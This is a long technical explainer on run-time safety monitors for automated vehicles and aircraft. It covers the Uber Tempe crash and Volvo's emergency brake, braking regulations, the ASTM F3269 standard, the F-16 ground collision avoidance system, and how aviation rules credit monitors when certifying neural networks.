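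The result does not mean that City Safety had an 85 per cent chance of saving her. Volvo chose the 20 variations around a single crash, and in all of them she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly at night. Recordings from two forward-facing cameras show her only from about two seconds before impact, although the NTSB noted that a person at the scene could see considerably more than one of the recordings shows.

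The simulated braking was also better than the system's stated limits suggest. City Safety could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would reduce 43 mph to 15 mph, but the simulation gave an impact speed below 10 mph. The car was already slowing for a planned turn, which may explain part of the difference. A real City Safety system might therefore have done worse than the simulation. But even a crash at 15 mph would have been much less severe than one at 39 mph, and an earlier warning might have made the operator look up.

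David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, thought Herzberg might have lived if the system had been able to intervene (Claims Journal, 2018).

Volvo simulated City Safety without Uber's software giving commands at the same time, so the 17 successes don't show how the two systems would have behaved together. City Safety had been switched off because of concern about that interaction.

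### A brake designed around a human driver

According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials said that the Volvo was designed for a human driver and that they could not at the time build their system on top of its automatic brake, City Safety. City Safety warned first and braked late, which makes sense when a person is driving, since most drivers react to the danger themselves and dislike a car that brakes unnecessarily.

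Each of these design choices needs new evidence once software is driving. A warning sound is useless unless the operator is ready to act on it or the software also receives the warning. The software may pass other road users at distances few people would choose, and so trigger the brake more often than a human driver does. If it receives no signal that another component has applied the brakes, it may treat the loss of speed as an error and try to accelerate.

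Leaving City Safety on without solving these problems would have been risky. If the software steered right around an obstacle while the emergency brake applied full force, the braking would leave less tyre grip for steering, and the car might hit something that either action alone might have avoided. Unnecessary braking also endangers people in the vehicles behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had 37 crashes and incidents while the software was driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The figures do not show whether unnecessary braking caused any of these collisions.

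Switching off City Safety removed a check that did not share the flaw in Uber's path prediction, because it had its own sensors and software. The NTSB criticized Uber for switching off the system's warning and brake "without replacing their full capabilities". Uber could have replaced the brake with an equivalent one of its own, but its software held back emergency braking as well. Both decisions therefore relied on the same distracted operator.

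Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with Volvo's warning and emergency brake active while Uber's own software drove. To resolve the conflict between the two systems, Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority in which circumstances. It had also removed action suppression, and it reported no increase in false alarms. However, the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so they are weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

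The rule that decides whether the driving software or the brake takes priority needs its own evidence, because wherever it favours the software, a software error could again override the brake. Developers who design the check and the driving software together, as some now do, can settle the rule from the start.

### Emergency braking as a regulated function

Regulators now treat automatic emergency braking as a function with its own performance tests. In the United States, NHTSA adopted the standard for light vehicles, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The speed of the car in Tempe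 was just within the range of the pedestrian requirement.

Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029. NHTSA made small amendments to the rule in November 2024, and its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed their effective date. The carmakers' main trade association sued to block the rule in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

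On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from 2029 to 1 September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* implies that the extension is settled. NHTSA also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

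The agency gave the delay as necessary because 2025 model-year cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. This bears on the Tempe simulations too, since it is a further reason to doubt that a 2017 Volvo's sensors would have worked perfectly at night.

Carmakers argue that the current standard would make cars brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Truck drivers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass can set off the brakes, the trucking magazine Land Line reports. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the proposed delay to the standard unnecessary. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), it called the delay especially confounding when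 the government was speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which use automatic braking themselves.

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and light vans in countries that use type approval. Its tests go up to 60 km/h (37 mph), slower than the car in Tempe was going. Amendments adopted in 2021 added a test with a bicycle and improved the provisions on false reactions, according to *UN R152* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In September 2025, Germany proposed further work on detecting pedestrians at night.

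The tests in both sets of rules measure how a car responds to a target in front of it, not how its emergency brake shares control with automated driving software. The UN's working party on automated vehicles took up part of this question in January 2026, when it approved draft amendments to several regulations and sent them to a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 6 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes the changes to Regulation 152, which include special provisions for vehicles with an automated driving system. The UN drafted these changes alongside a separate regulation for approving the automated driving system as a whole.

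## The ASTM F3269 standard: an unapproved function inside an approved boundary

ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard for aircraft, makes the choice of which command takes priority part of the design from the start. Uber and Volvo settled that question for braking only after a fatal crash. Under the standard, a switch connects either the decision layer or a fallback to the controls, never both, and the monitor alone chooses between them. The decision layer can be a neural network, a program bought from another industry, or anything else that never went through aviation's usual development process. The standard calls this method run-time assurance. Evidence that the safety layer will keep the aircraft safe in operation replaces some or all of the evidence about how engineers developed the decision layer.

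### From Simplex to F3269

The design predates the current interest in machine learning. In 1998 Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a more capable one misbehaves. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. In 2001 Sha applied the idea to aerospace and described it as using simplicity to control complexity.

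In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the standard's second edition, trace the standard back to these two papers and describe the steps in between. A 2013 US Air Force study called the Simplex idea "run-time assurance". A 2015 study added multiple fallbacks and extended the method from flight control to route guidance and fleet planning. In 2016, researchers working on autopilots for light aircraft pointed out that the decision layer need not be a complete black box, so a developer can claim partial credit for whatever development evidence the layer has.

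ASTM International, an American standards body, published the first edition of F3269 in 2017 and the second in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two, shows what changed. The first edition was for unmanned aircraft, and its monitor checked only the state of the aircraft. In the second, the monitor may also check the decision layer's commands directly, and developers may apply the method to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. Engineers from the FAA and Boeing took part in the revision, but the standard is not an FAA rule. The Japanese Standards Association lists the 2021 edition as the current one in ASTM's 2026 volume.

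### Four parts and their level of rigour

The second edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the safety layer into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. For example, a neural network might be flying an unmanned survey aircraft down towards a field.

The input manager first checks each sensor reading separately, for example whether a compass heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees and whether the message arrived on time and intact. It then checks whether the readings agree with one another. If the altimeter shows a drop of 200 metres in one second while another sensor shows a descent of 10 metres per second, at least one of them is wrong. The neural network may use unchecked data, but the monitor and the fallback may use only checked data.

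The safety monitor compares the aircraft's state, the network's commands, or both with a trigger threshold. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function. Here the fallback is a simple autopilot that pulls up and levels off. Only the monitor controls the switch, which passes on exactly one set of commands at a time. The fallback must have its commands ready when the monitor selects it. A person can serve as the decision layer or as the fallback.

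The input manager, monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of rigour that the decision layer would otherwise have needed. If a wrong command from the network could cause a catastrophe, the network's task calls for level A, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that all four parts must then meet level A. F3269 sets no minimum level for the network itself. Conventional aviation guidance is stricter and normally calls for at least level C for the constrained function when its failure could be catastrophic.

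The strict work on the monitor is smaller than it would be for the network, but it can still go wrong. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to turn short descriptions of monitors into program code for experimental aircraft. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a second tool that proves whether the generated code matches the description. While testing it, they found that Copilot had been producing code with memory errors and wrong results. For example, one function returned 1 for an input of zero when it should have returned 0. Copilot's developers have fixed these faults. Such a proof shows that the code matches the description, but someone still has to show that the description covers the right danger.

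### When the monitor must trigger

The monitor must trigger before the aircraft is in danger, because the fallback needs time and space to work. The switching rule therefore requires that the fallback be able to recover the aircraft from any state the aircraft can reach before the monitor triggers.

Let R be the set of states from which the fallback, including its delay, can keep the aircraft within its safe limits. Let x′ be a state that the decision layer could bring about before the monitor's next check. The decision layer may stay in control only if

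x′ ∈ R for every possible x′

"Every possible" includes states that result from unexpected commands, so the condition does not depend on how good the neural network is, as long as the network cannot move the aircraft faster than the calculation assumes.

Suppose the survey aircraft is descending at 10 m/s. Half a second passes between detection and the start of the pull-up, and the descent continues at the same rate during that time. The fallback then pulls up at a net 1 g, an upward acceleration of 9.8 m/s². With v for the rate of descent, t for the delay and a for the acceleration, the height lost before the aircraft levels off is

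h = v × t + v² / (2a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 9.8) ≈ 5 + 5 = 10 metres

The monitor must trigger with some margin above 10 metres, because the descent can get faster between checks. If it checks ten times a second, the network could accelerate the aircraft downward at 1 g for a tenth of a second before the next check. The aircraft would then be about a metre lower and descending at 11 m/s, and it would need nearly 12 metres to level off. The monitor should therefore trigger no lower than about 13 metres. If the altimeter can read 3 metres too high, the threshold rises to about 16 metres.

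The second term grows with the square of the speed. At 20 m/s the aircraft loses about 30 metres before levelling off, three times as much as at 10 m/s.

In F3269, the predefined bounds are the limits that the aircraft must never cross, such as a minimum height above the field. The trigger threshold lies inside these bounds, and the fallback is in control in the recovery region between the two. If the aircraft crosses the bounds, the safety layer has failed, even if the aircraft doesn't crash. The developer must account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

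Nesti and colleagues applied the rule to a laboratory pendulum that has to balance upright on a rotating arm. A neural network kept it balanced, and a conventional controller was the fallback. Four numbers describe the state x: two angles and the speeds at which they change. The researchers estimated the set of recoverable states and expressed it as a single index:

index = xᵀPx

P is a 4 × 4 table of constants calculated for the fallback. When the index is 0, the pendulum is perfectly balanced, and when it is 1, the pendulum is at the edge of the estimated set. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when it fell below 0.1. With a single threshold, control could have flipped rapidly back and forth, which F3269 calls chattering and tells designers to prevent.

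The pendulum's monitor checked only the current state, not the next one, so it did not strictly meet the condition above. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the look-ahead. They left it out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and the omission caused no failures in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but evidence at level A would have to show that the monitor strictly meets the condition.

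### Coverage and the permitted operation

The height calculation is valid only where the monitor can measure height and the aircraft can pull up. F3269 requires the developer to work out the coverage of the safety layer as a set of operating points:

coverage = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each F is the set of points at which one fallback can recover the aircraft, and each M is the set of points at which one monitor can detect trouble. The coverage is the set of points that lie in at least one F and at least one M. The developer must ensure that the aircraft operates only at those points.

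Suppose the survey aircraft measures its height with a laser that is unreliable over water, and its pull-up works only at 15 m/s or faster. A customer wants to survey fields and a lake at speeds between 10 and 30 m/s. The safety layer covers only the fields, at 15 to 30 m/s. The neural network may be able to fly well over the lake at 12 m/s, but the operator is not allowed to use it there. Nagarajan and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such a gap: add a monitor or fallback that closes it, or prohibit the operation. A radar altimeter might extend the coverage to the lake, and a parachute might extend it to speeds below 15 m/s.

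The formula requires only that some monitor and some fallback exist at each point. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable fallback. A monitor that detects when the aircraft is leaving its permitted area is no help if the only fallback is a pull-up.

Whether a fallback is acceptable can also depend on location. In an example the German Aerospace Center contributed to the standard, a cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area. The drone flies over unpopulated land, where a crash endangers few people, and the monitor must trigger the fallback before the drone can reach a town.

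### Ground collision avoidance in fighters

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. The first example in F3269 is a system of this type, with the pilot as the unassured function. Even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness during a tight turn.

Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, as Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* explains. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

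The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The total has since reached at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to Lockheed Martin figures in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

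The count comes from the manufacturer and doesn't show how often the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the system's effectiveness at 98 per cent for crashes in which a pilot flies into the ground, which cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Even without a reliable rate, the saves are strong evidence of a kind that simulation cannot provide, because in each one a real decision layer had failed and the fallback recovered a real aircraft.

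The developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a generous safety margin would have caused constant interventions. According to AFRL, the system therefore starts its recovery only at the last instant. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on it not activating unnecessarily.

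Auto GCAS also has gaps in coverage. The F-16 version does not act at low speed, because the aircraft may lack the performance to recover. On the F-35, which has had the system since 2019, an automatic throttle makes low-speed recoveries possible, so a better fallback has widened the coverage. The system also depends on other equipment on board. In January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16V that had not yet received Auto GCAS. A former instructor pilot warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system might not have helped, because it takes its data from the mission computer and cannot work if that computer has failed.

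Civil aircraft do not yet have an FAA-approved equivalent. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a route to certification for light aircraft, in which an already-approved autopilot would fly the recovery. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. An experimental system based on NASA software made 53 flights for the project, totaling 61.3 hours, with few unnecessary activations.

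A larger study of NASA's software was less favourable on that point. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, simulated more than 60,000 situations, and the system protected the aircraft in 98.5 per cent of them. They then replayed the recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights and found that the system would have taken over without need in over 30 per cent of them, mostly near airports. That is about one affected flight for every 75 minutes of recorded flying.

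Some of these activations came from errors in the recorded altitudes, so the figure probably overstates the problem. But every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, so designers have to suppress the system near runways. The system gives no protection inside these suppression zones, but if the zones are too small, it interrupts normal landings. The two studies' results probably differ because one covered only 53 test flights and the other covered thousands of ordinary flights, and because the software versions may have differed.

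### Learned controllers with a monitor

The decision layer in the F-16 is a person. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a test by Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, that used a neural network instead. The network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images of a runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steered by that estimate.

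Three monitors estimated the same distance in other ways. The first used satellite positioning, the second found the painted line with a conventional image-processing program, and the third calculated the aircraft's movement from its accelerations. The safety layer used whichever estimate had the smallest expected error. If the aircraft was heading too far from the centreline, the safety layer slowed or stopped it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stopped on the runway less often.

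To provoke errors, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, when the light was different. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

The result shows that monitors can catch a badly trained network without information about what is wrong with it. But the task was favourable, because an aircraft on the ground can stop and satellite positioning provides a simple, independent measure of where it is. Cofer himself noted that it may not always be possible to build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. No simple sensor reading shows whether a shape in a camera image is a person, and a monitor that relies on the same perception as the decision layer may make the same mistakes.

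*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) addresses a similar problem by combining run-time monitoring with a statistical analysis of the neural network, and relates both to EASA's objectives for machine learning. The monitor supplements the evidence about the network but does not replace it.

Nesti and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot that a neural network drove along a corridor. The monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. As the distance shrank, the monitor limited the robot's speed to 1.5 m/s, then limited it to 1 m/s, and then stopped the robot. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving robot, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. The network and the monitor ran on the same chip, in separate partitions that kept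 a fault or an intruder in one from reaching the other.

### Updating the decision layer after approval

Besides offering a way to approve functions that could not otherwise be approved, F3269 is meant to make those functions easier to change. The 2021 edition lists "rapid design iterations" of the decision layer, during and after initial certification, as a benefit that saves time and money. Its stated aim is to minimise later modifications to the approval. Cofer, more ambitiously, hoped that the FAA would let operators develop the function further, along with its avionics and sensors, as the aircraft's missions changed, without recertifying the aircraft.

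The argument for this is sound in principle, because the set of recoverable states depends on the aircraft, the fallback and the delays, and not on the decision layer. In the pendulum experiment, the researchers calculated the switching rule from the conventional controller alone. The calculation would have remained valid with a different network, as long as that network produced its commands on time and could not move the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks.

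No civil authority appears to have granted such freedom for a certified aircraft. According to the 2021 edition of the ASTM standard, there was no accepted formal guidance at the time for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with functions of this kind. Nagarajan and colleagues, who included an FAA software specialist, called updates after certification a goal but gave no example of one. Cofer and LeClair and colleagues don't report one either. An exception may exist, since these accounts date from 2020 to 2024 and an authority could have agreed to such an arrangement without publishing it. Without a known precedent, an applicant would have to negotiate the terms with the authority.

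Those terms would have to exclude several kinds of updates that would undermine the evidence for the safety layer even if its code did not change.

Higher speed is the simplest case. If a new version of the survey aircraft's network descends at 20 m/s instead of 10, the 16-metre threshold is too low. The aircraft loses 10 metres before the pull-up begins, which leaves 6 metres for a pull-up that needs 20. Even with a perfect altimeter, it hits the ground at about 17 m/s. A monitor that recalculates its threshold from the current speed would trigger in time, and F3269 allows such thresholds. The developer would still have to show that the altimeter and the pull-up work as expected at 20 m/s.

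The corridor robot shows how easily a safety layer can come to depend on the speeds the decision layer commands. Nesti and colleagues tested the monitor's forward distances near the robot's top speed of about 3 m/s. They made the side distances smaller because larger ones would have stopped the robot too often in the two-metre-wide corridor. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but that limit was a property of the network, which the design otherwise treated as untrustworthy.

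The researchers then doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack. The robot began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training, and the monitor repeatedly limited the robot's speed. It reached the end of the corridor without a collision or an emergency stop. But the original reason for the small side distances no longer applied at 2 m/s, and one successful run does not replace it. An update that made the network faster would have the same effect as the attack. The developers would have to move the speed limit into the safety layer to keep the decision layer free to change.

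New sensors can interfere with the ones the monitor uses, as Uber's added radars could have done with Volvo's. New sensors also add weight. If a heavier camera reduced the survey aircraft's pull-up from 1 g to 0.8 g, the aircraft would lose over a metre more height at 10 m/s. If the monitor or the fallback uses data from the new sensor, the input manager has to check that data, so the update changes the safety layer as well.

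A larger network may need more computing time. In the pendulum experiment, the safety layer needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest recorded response took 3.98 milliseconds. The monitor switched to the fallback when a command was late. A slightly slower network would therefore have caused more switches, even if its commands were better.

More frequent fallbacks are the hardest change to detect in advance, because each one may look like a success even as the accident rate rises with the number of activations. The fallback may also carry its own risks, such as stopping an aircraft on an active runway. The 2017 edition of F3269 warned that repeated use of a fallback during one flight may mean the decision layer is not working properly. The main text of the 2021 edition omits this warning but tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor decision layer.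 An authority that let developers release updates freely would need to tighten the older warning into a maximum activation rate. The developer would have to meet that limit in tests before releasing each new version, and the operator would have to keep measuring the rate in service.

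## Aviation rules for learned components: how much a monitor can excuse

Unlike ASTM F3269, the guidance that aircraft manufacturers normally follow sets a minimum level of rigour for a neural network inside a strict safety layer. If a network's errors could cause a catastrophe, a monitor and fallback developed to level A can lower the network's requirement from level A to level C, but no lower. Level C is still demanding, and the aviation industry's standard on how a learned component can meet it was a draft in late October 2026.

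Manufacturers have reasons to try anyway. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* gives perception in poor visibility and the prediction of good flight paths as examples of tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve or solves less efficiently. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

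### The broken chain from requirement to code

Suppose an aircraft must stay on the runway after touchdown. From this requirement, engineers derive a second one, that a camera system must measure the aircraft's distance from the centreline to within half a metre. They then derive detailed software requirements, such as finding both edges of the painted line, taking the midpoint and converting pixels to metres. A programmer writes a few lines of code for each. A reviewer can start at any line of code and work back to the aircraft's requirement, and the developer must justify or remove any code that can't be traced to a requirement.

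The developers of a neural network instead collect images labelled with the correct distance, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs match the labels. According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, this breaks the chain. The designer can still state what the whole network must do but cannot derive the detailed requirements below that. The learned numbers take their place, and nobody can tell which requirement a particular number serves.

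Even full code coverage shows almost nothing about how a neural network will respond to a new image. In conventional software, measuring coverage reveals code that requirements-based tests never reach. But a program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a single image exercises nearly all of them.

Learned components also make failure analysis harder. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects up through the system, but the FAA warns that a neural network's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance. The agency expects its general regulations to be adequate for learned components, because they require that equipment work as intended and that the effects of failures be limited, but it considers the existing software and hardware guidance inadequate.

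The FAA's strategy treats the trained network as a mathematical function that needs new methods of assurance, and treats the software and hardware that compute the function as ordinary engineering. Conventional evidence can therefore show that the aircraft's computer calculates the network correctly, but not that the network gives the right distance.

### What ARP4754 lets a monitor lower

Before developers apply DO-178 to a program, they need to know its level. They use ARP4754, the industry guide to developing whole aircraft systems, to assign a level to each function and then to the hardware and software that carry it out. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independent parts, developers may assign level A to one and no lower than level C to the other, or level B to both.

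*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how these allocations work when one part is a neural network. In the simplest design, a level A monitor disconnects a level C function when its output is wrong. This suits functions the aircraft can do without. If losing the function would be dangerous, the aircraft also needs a backup. With conventional software, the primary function can be level A and the backup level C. If the primary function is learned, the levels are reversed, because only the backup can plausibly reach level A. A design that combines a monitor and a backup needs both at level A.

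Lowering software from level A to level C reduces the number of objectives in the current edition of DO-178 only from 71 to 62. The larger saving is in independent checking, since someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the objectives at level A and 5 at level C. Level C also drops the most exhaustive coverage tests, but developers must still trace source code back to detailed requirements, as they must at every level above D. A monitor can therefore relieve a network's developers of much independent checking, but they would still need traceability that a network cannot provide.

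A manufacturer can take this credit only once. Suppose an aircraft has two independent landing systems that check each other, one guided by radio beams and the other by cameras. The manufacturer develops the radio system to level A and uses it to justify level C for the camera system. Inside the camera system, a monitor checks a neural network. The manufacturer may not use this monitor to lower the network from C to D or E, because the network's level C already depends on the radio system catching its errors. Without this rule, a designer could keep adding safeguards until a network that contributes to a catastrophic failure needed almost no development evidence.

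### Three conditions for a strict wrapper

Fenn and colleagues call the monitor, switch and fallback together a "wrapper". If the wrapper has to meet level A, they conclude that current processes impose three conditions:

- The learned function must meet at least level C, and only if the manufacturer has not already taken credit elsewhere.
- The wrapper must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions.
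- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think developers can probably meet the condition on monitor failure through independence, partitioning or isolation, the same methods that protect one conventional program from another. They doubt developers can meet the other two conditions.

Their doubt about level C arises because the industry has no broadly accepted way to calculate how often a network will fail dangerously, or to show that its development was rigorous enough. The monitor was supposed to make up for this missing evidence, but the allocation rules still require much of it.

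The detection condition is difficult for a different reason. An electronic throttle's monitor can calculate an upper limit on torque from the pedal position, but a runway camera's monitor has no comparably simple check. It can reject an estimate of 500 metres from the centreline as absurd, but an estimate of 1.5 metres is plausible even when it is wrong.

One alternative is to check the network's input and reject images unlike those in its training data. Many detectors of this kind are themselves learned, so the monitor raises the same certification problem as the network. Another alternative is to check whether the aircraft is within the network's operational design domain, which works only if someone has described that domain completely. Stefani et al. (2026) report that EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate this completeness, and describe a fundamental engineering gap in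 how to do it. If ten conditions, such as sun angle, rain and paint wear, each have five settings, they make almost ten million combinations. Testing every combination would still miss any condition that nobody had listed.

A network can also fail on an ordinary image from inside the domain. Fenn and colleagues call such inputs "surprises". Because these inputs are unknown in advance, nobody can write a specification for a monitor that detects them.

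A separate sensor can help with known weaknesses. If a network performs badly in low light, the monitor can use a light meter to determine when to switch to the fallback. Fenn and colleagues recount an objection from Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who argue that the main system's perception will surely be better resourced and more capable than the monitor's. They propose that the monitor build its model of the surroundings from the same sensors as the main system. That gives the monitor better data, but it also exposes both layers to the same sensor faults. The safer choice probably depends on whether blind spots in a simple sensor are more common than faults in a shared one.

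Even the light meter depends on evidence from the network's development. Engineers discover that the network performs badly below a certain brightness while developing it to level C. If they build that threshold into the monitor, a level A component relies on a finding established with level C rigour. Shared image processing can create a similar dependency. Networks usually receive cropped and rescaled images. If the monitor used those images too, the cropping software would have to meet level A, because an error in it could make the monitor's output wrong.

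Fenn and colleagues cite Auto GCAS as compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation. But Auto GCAS compares a fighter's predicted path with a terrain map, which is much easier to specify than a check on what a camera has seen. Separate approval is economical only if the monitor costs much less to develop than the function it constrains, and that may not be true for perception.

### Correcting an output instead of blocking it

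Some designs adjust a network's output rather than switch to a fallback. Fenn and colleagues examined several that originated in research on cars.

One design enlarges the boxes that a network draws around objects in an image. Developers score each box by dividing the area it shares with the object's true box by the area the two cover together. Suppose the network draws a box 100 pixels wide, and its lowest score in training was 0.8. In the worst case, the true box is 125 pixels wide and extends 25 pixels beyond one edge. The software doesn't know which edge, so it must add 25 pixels on both sides, for a width of 150. If s is the lowest score, the enlargement factor is

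k = 2/s − 1

For s = 0.8, k is 1.5, and for s = 0.5 it is 3. As s approaches zero, the required box grows without limit. An object that the network misses has no box to enlarge, so the method offers no protection against the most dangerous error. The guarantee also holds only if the scores in service are no worse than in training.

Another design replaces a doubtful estimate with a safe one. For example, a network estimates the friction between the tyres and the road, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty is too high, the software uses the lowest plausible friction instead. This fails when the network is wrong but reports low uncertainty. Some versions also tolerate more uncertainty in situations that seem less risky. Fenn and colleagues object that this reduces the margins that aviation's fail-safe principles reserve for unforeseen conditions, and they think the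 method in its current form is unlikely to be acceptable for critical functions.

A third design divides the inputs between a network and a conventional program, as in one proposal for ACAS Xu that uses a lookup table wherever the networks perform badly. Only one of the two handles any given input, so neither protects against the other's errors. Both must therefore meet the full assurance level required for the function.

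### A draft standard that stops at level C

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International, which publishes ARP4754, and EUROCAE has been working on a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Two of the Fenn paper's authors belonged to the committee.

In August 2025, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee described a draft of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) to the FAA. The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it for a component that needs an assurance level above C. It also leaves out human factors and information security.

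The draft fills the gap between system requirements and code by treating the learned model and its data processing as one unit, a "machine learning constituent". Conventional standards apply above this unit and to the ordinary software and hardware that implement it. Developers meet objectives for data, training and verification within the unit, and these get stricter as the level rises. The deployed model counts as software that is qualified if it is correct and not qualified otherwise.

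Level C is thus both the lowest level that ARP4754 allows for a constrained function whose errors could be catastrophic and the highest level that the draft supports. A manufacturer could apparently use a level A wrapper to lower a network's required level to C, then use the draft to show that the network meets it. The draft's wording appears to permit this, because its limit applies to the component's own level, which takes the architecture into account. If authorities accept the standard, this approach would resolve Fenn and colleagues' doubt about level C, but the detection condition would remain as difficult to meet as before.

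Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, the committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027. Even after publication, the standard will be a voluntary recommended practice until an authority accepts it as a way to comply with the authority's rules.

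### The FAA's distinction between learned and learning systems

The FAA calls a system "learned" if it finishes training before approval and "learning" if it continues to change in operation. An authority can assess a learned system as a fixed design, but it cannot assess every version of a learning system, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA suggests that learning systems might require new regulations, such as recurrent certification. It gives these systems low priority and expected them to remain in early research for more than three years.

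A manufacturer may collect data in service, retrain a learned network and release a new version, but each version must go through safety assurance again. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often manufacturers can update, and it wants methods that scale the assurance work to the revision.

For conventional software, change impact analysis traces the parts a change affects, but retraining can change nearly every parameter in a network, so the trace has no obvious place to stop. With a level A wrapper, the manufacturer repeats the work on the network only at level C. The developer must also check that the new network has not acquired failures that the old monitor cannot detect.

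The roadmap does not set a fixed credit for a monitor. It lists run-time assurance as a research topic with three questions to answer: whether the designers built the evaluation model correctly, how confident anyone can be that the fallback will keep the aircraft safe, and why the fallback is not the primary system if it can guarantee safety.

The last question has a good answer when the fallback does a simpler job than the network. An automatic pull-up, for example, can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground but cannot fly its mission. The answer is weaker when the fallback has to do the same job. In the ACAS Xu proposal, a lookup table could in principle handle every input, and the networks mainly save memory and power.

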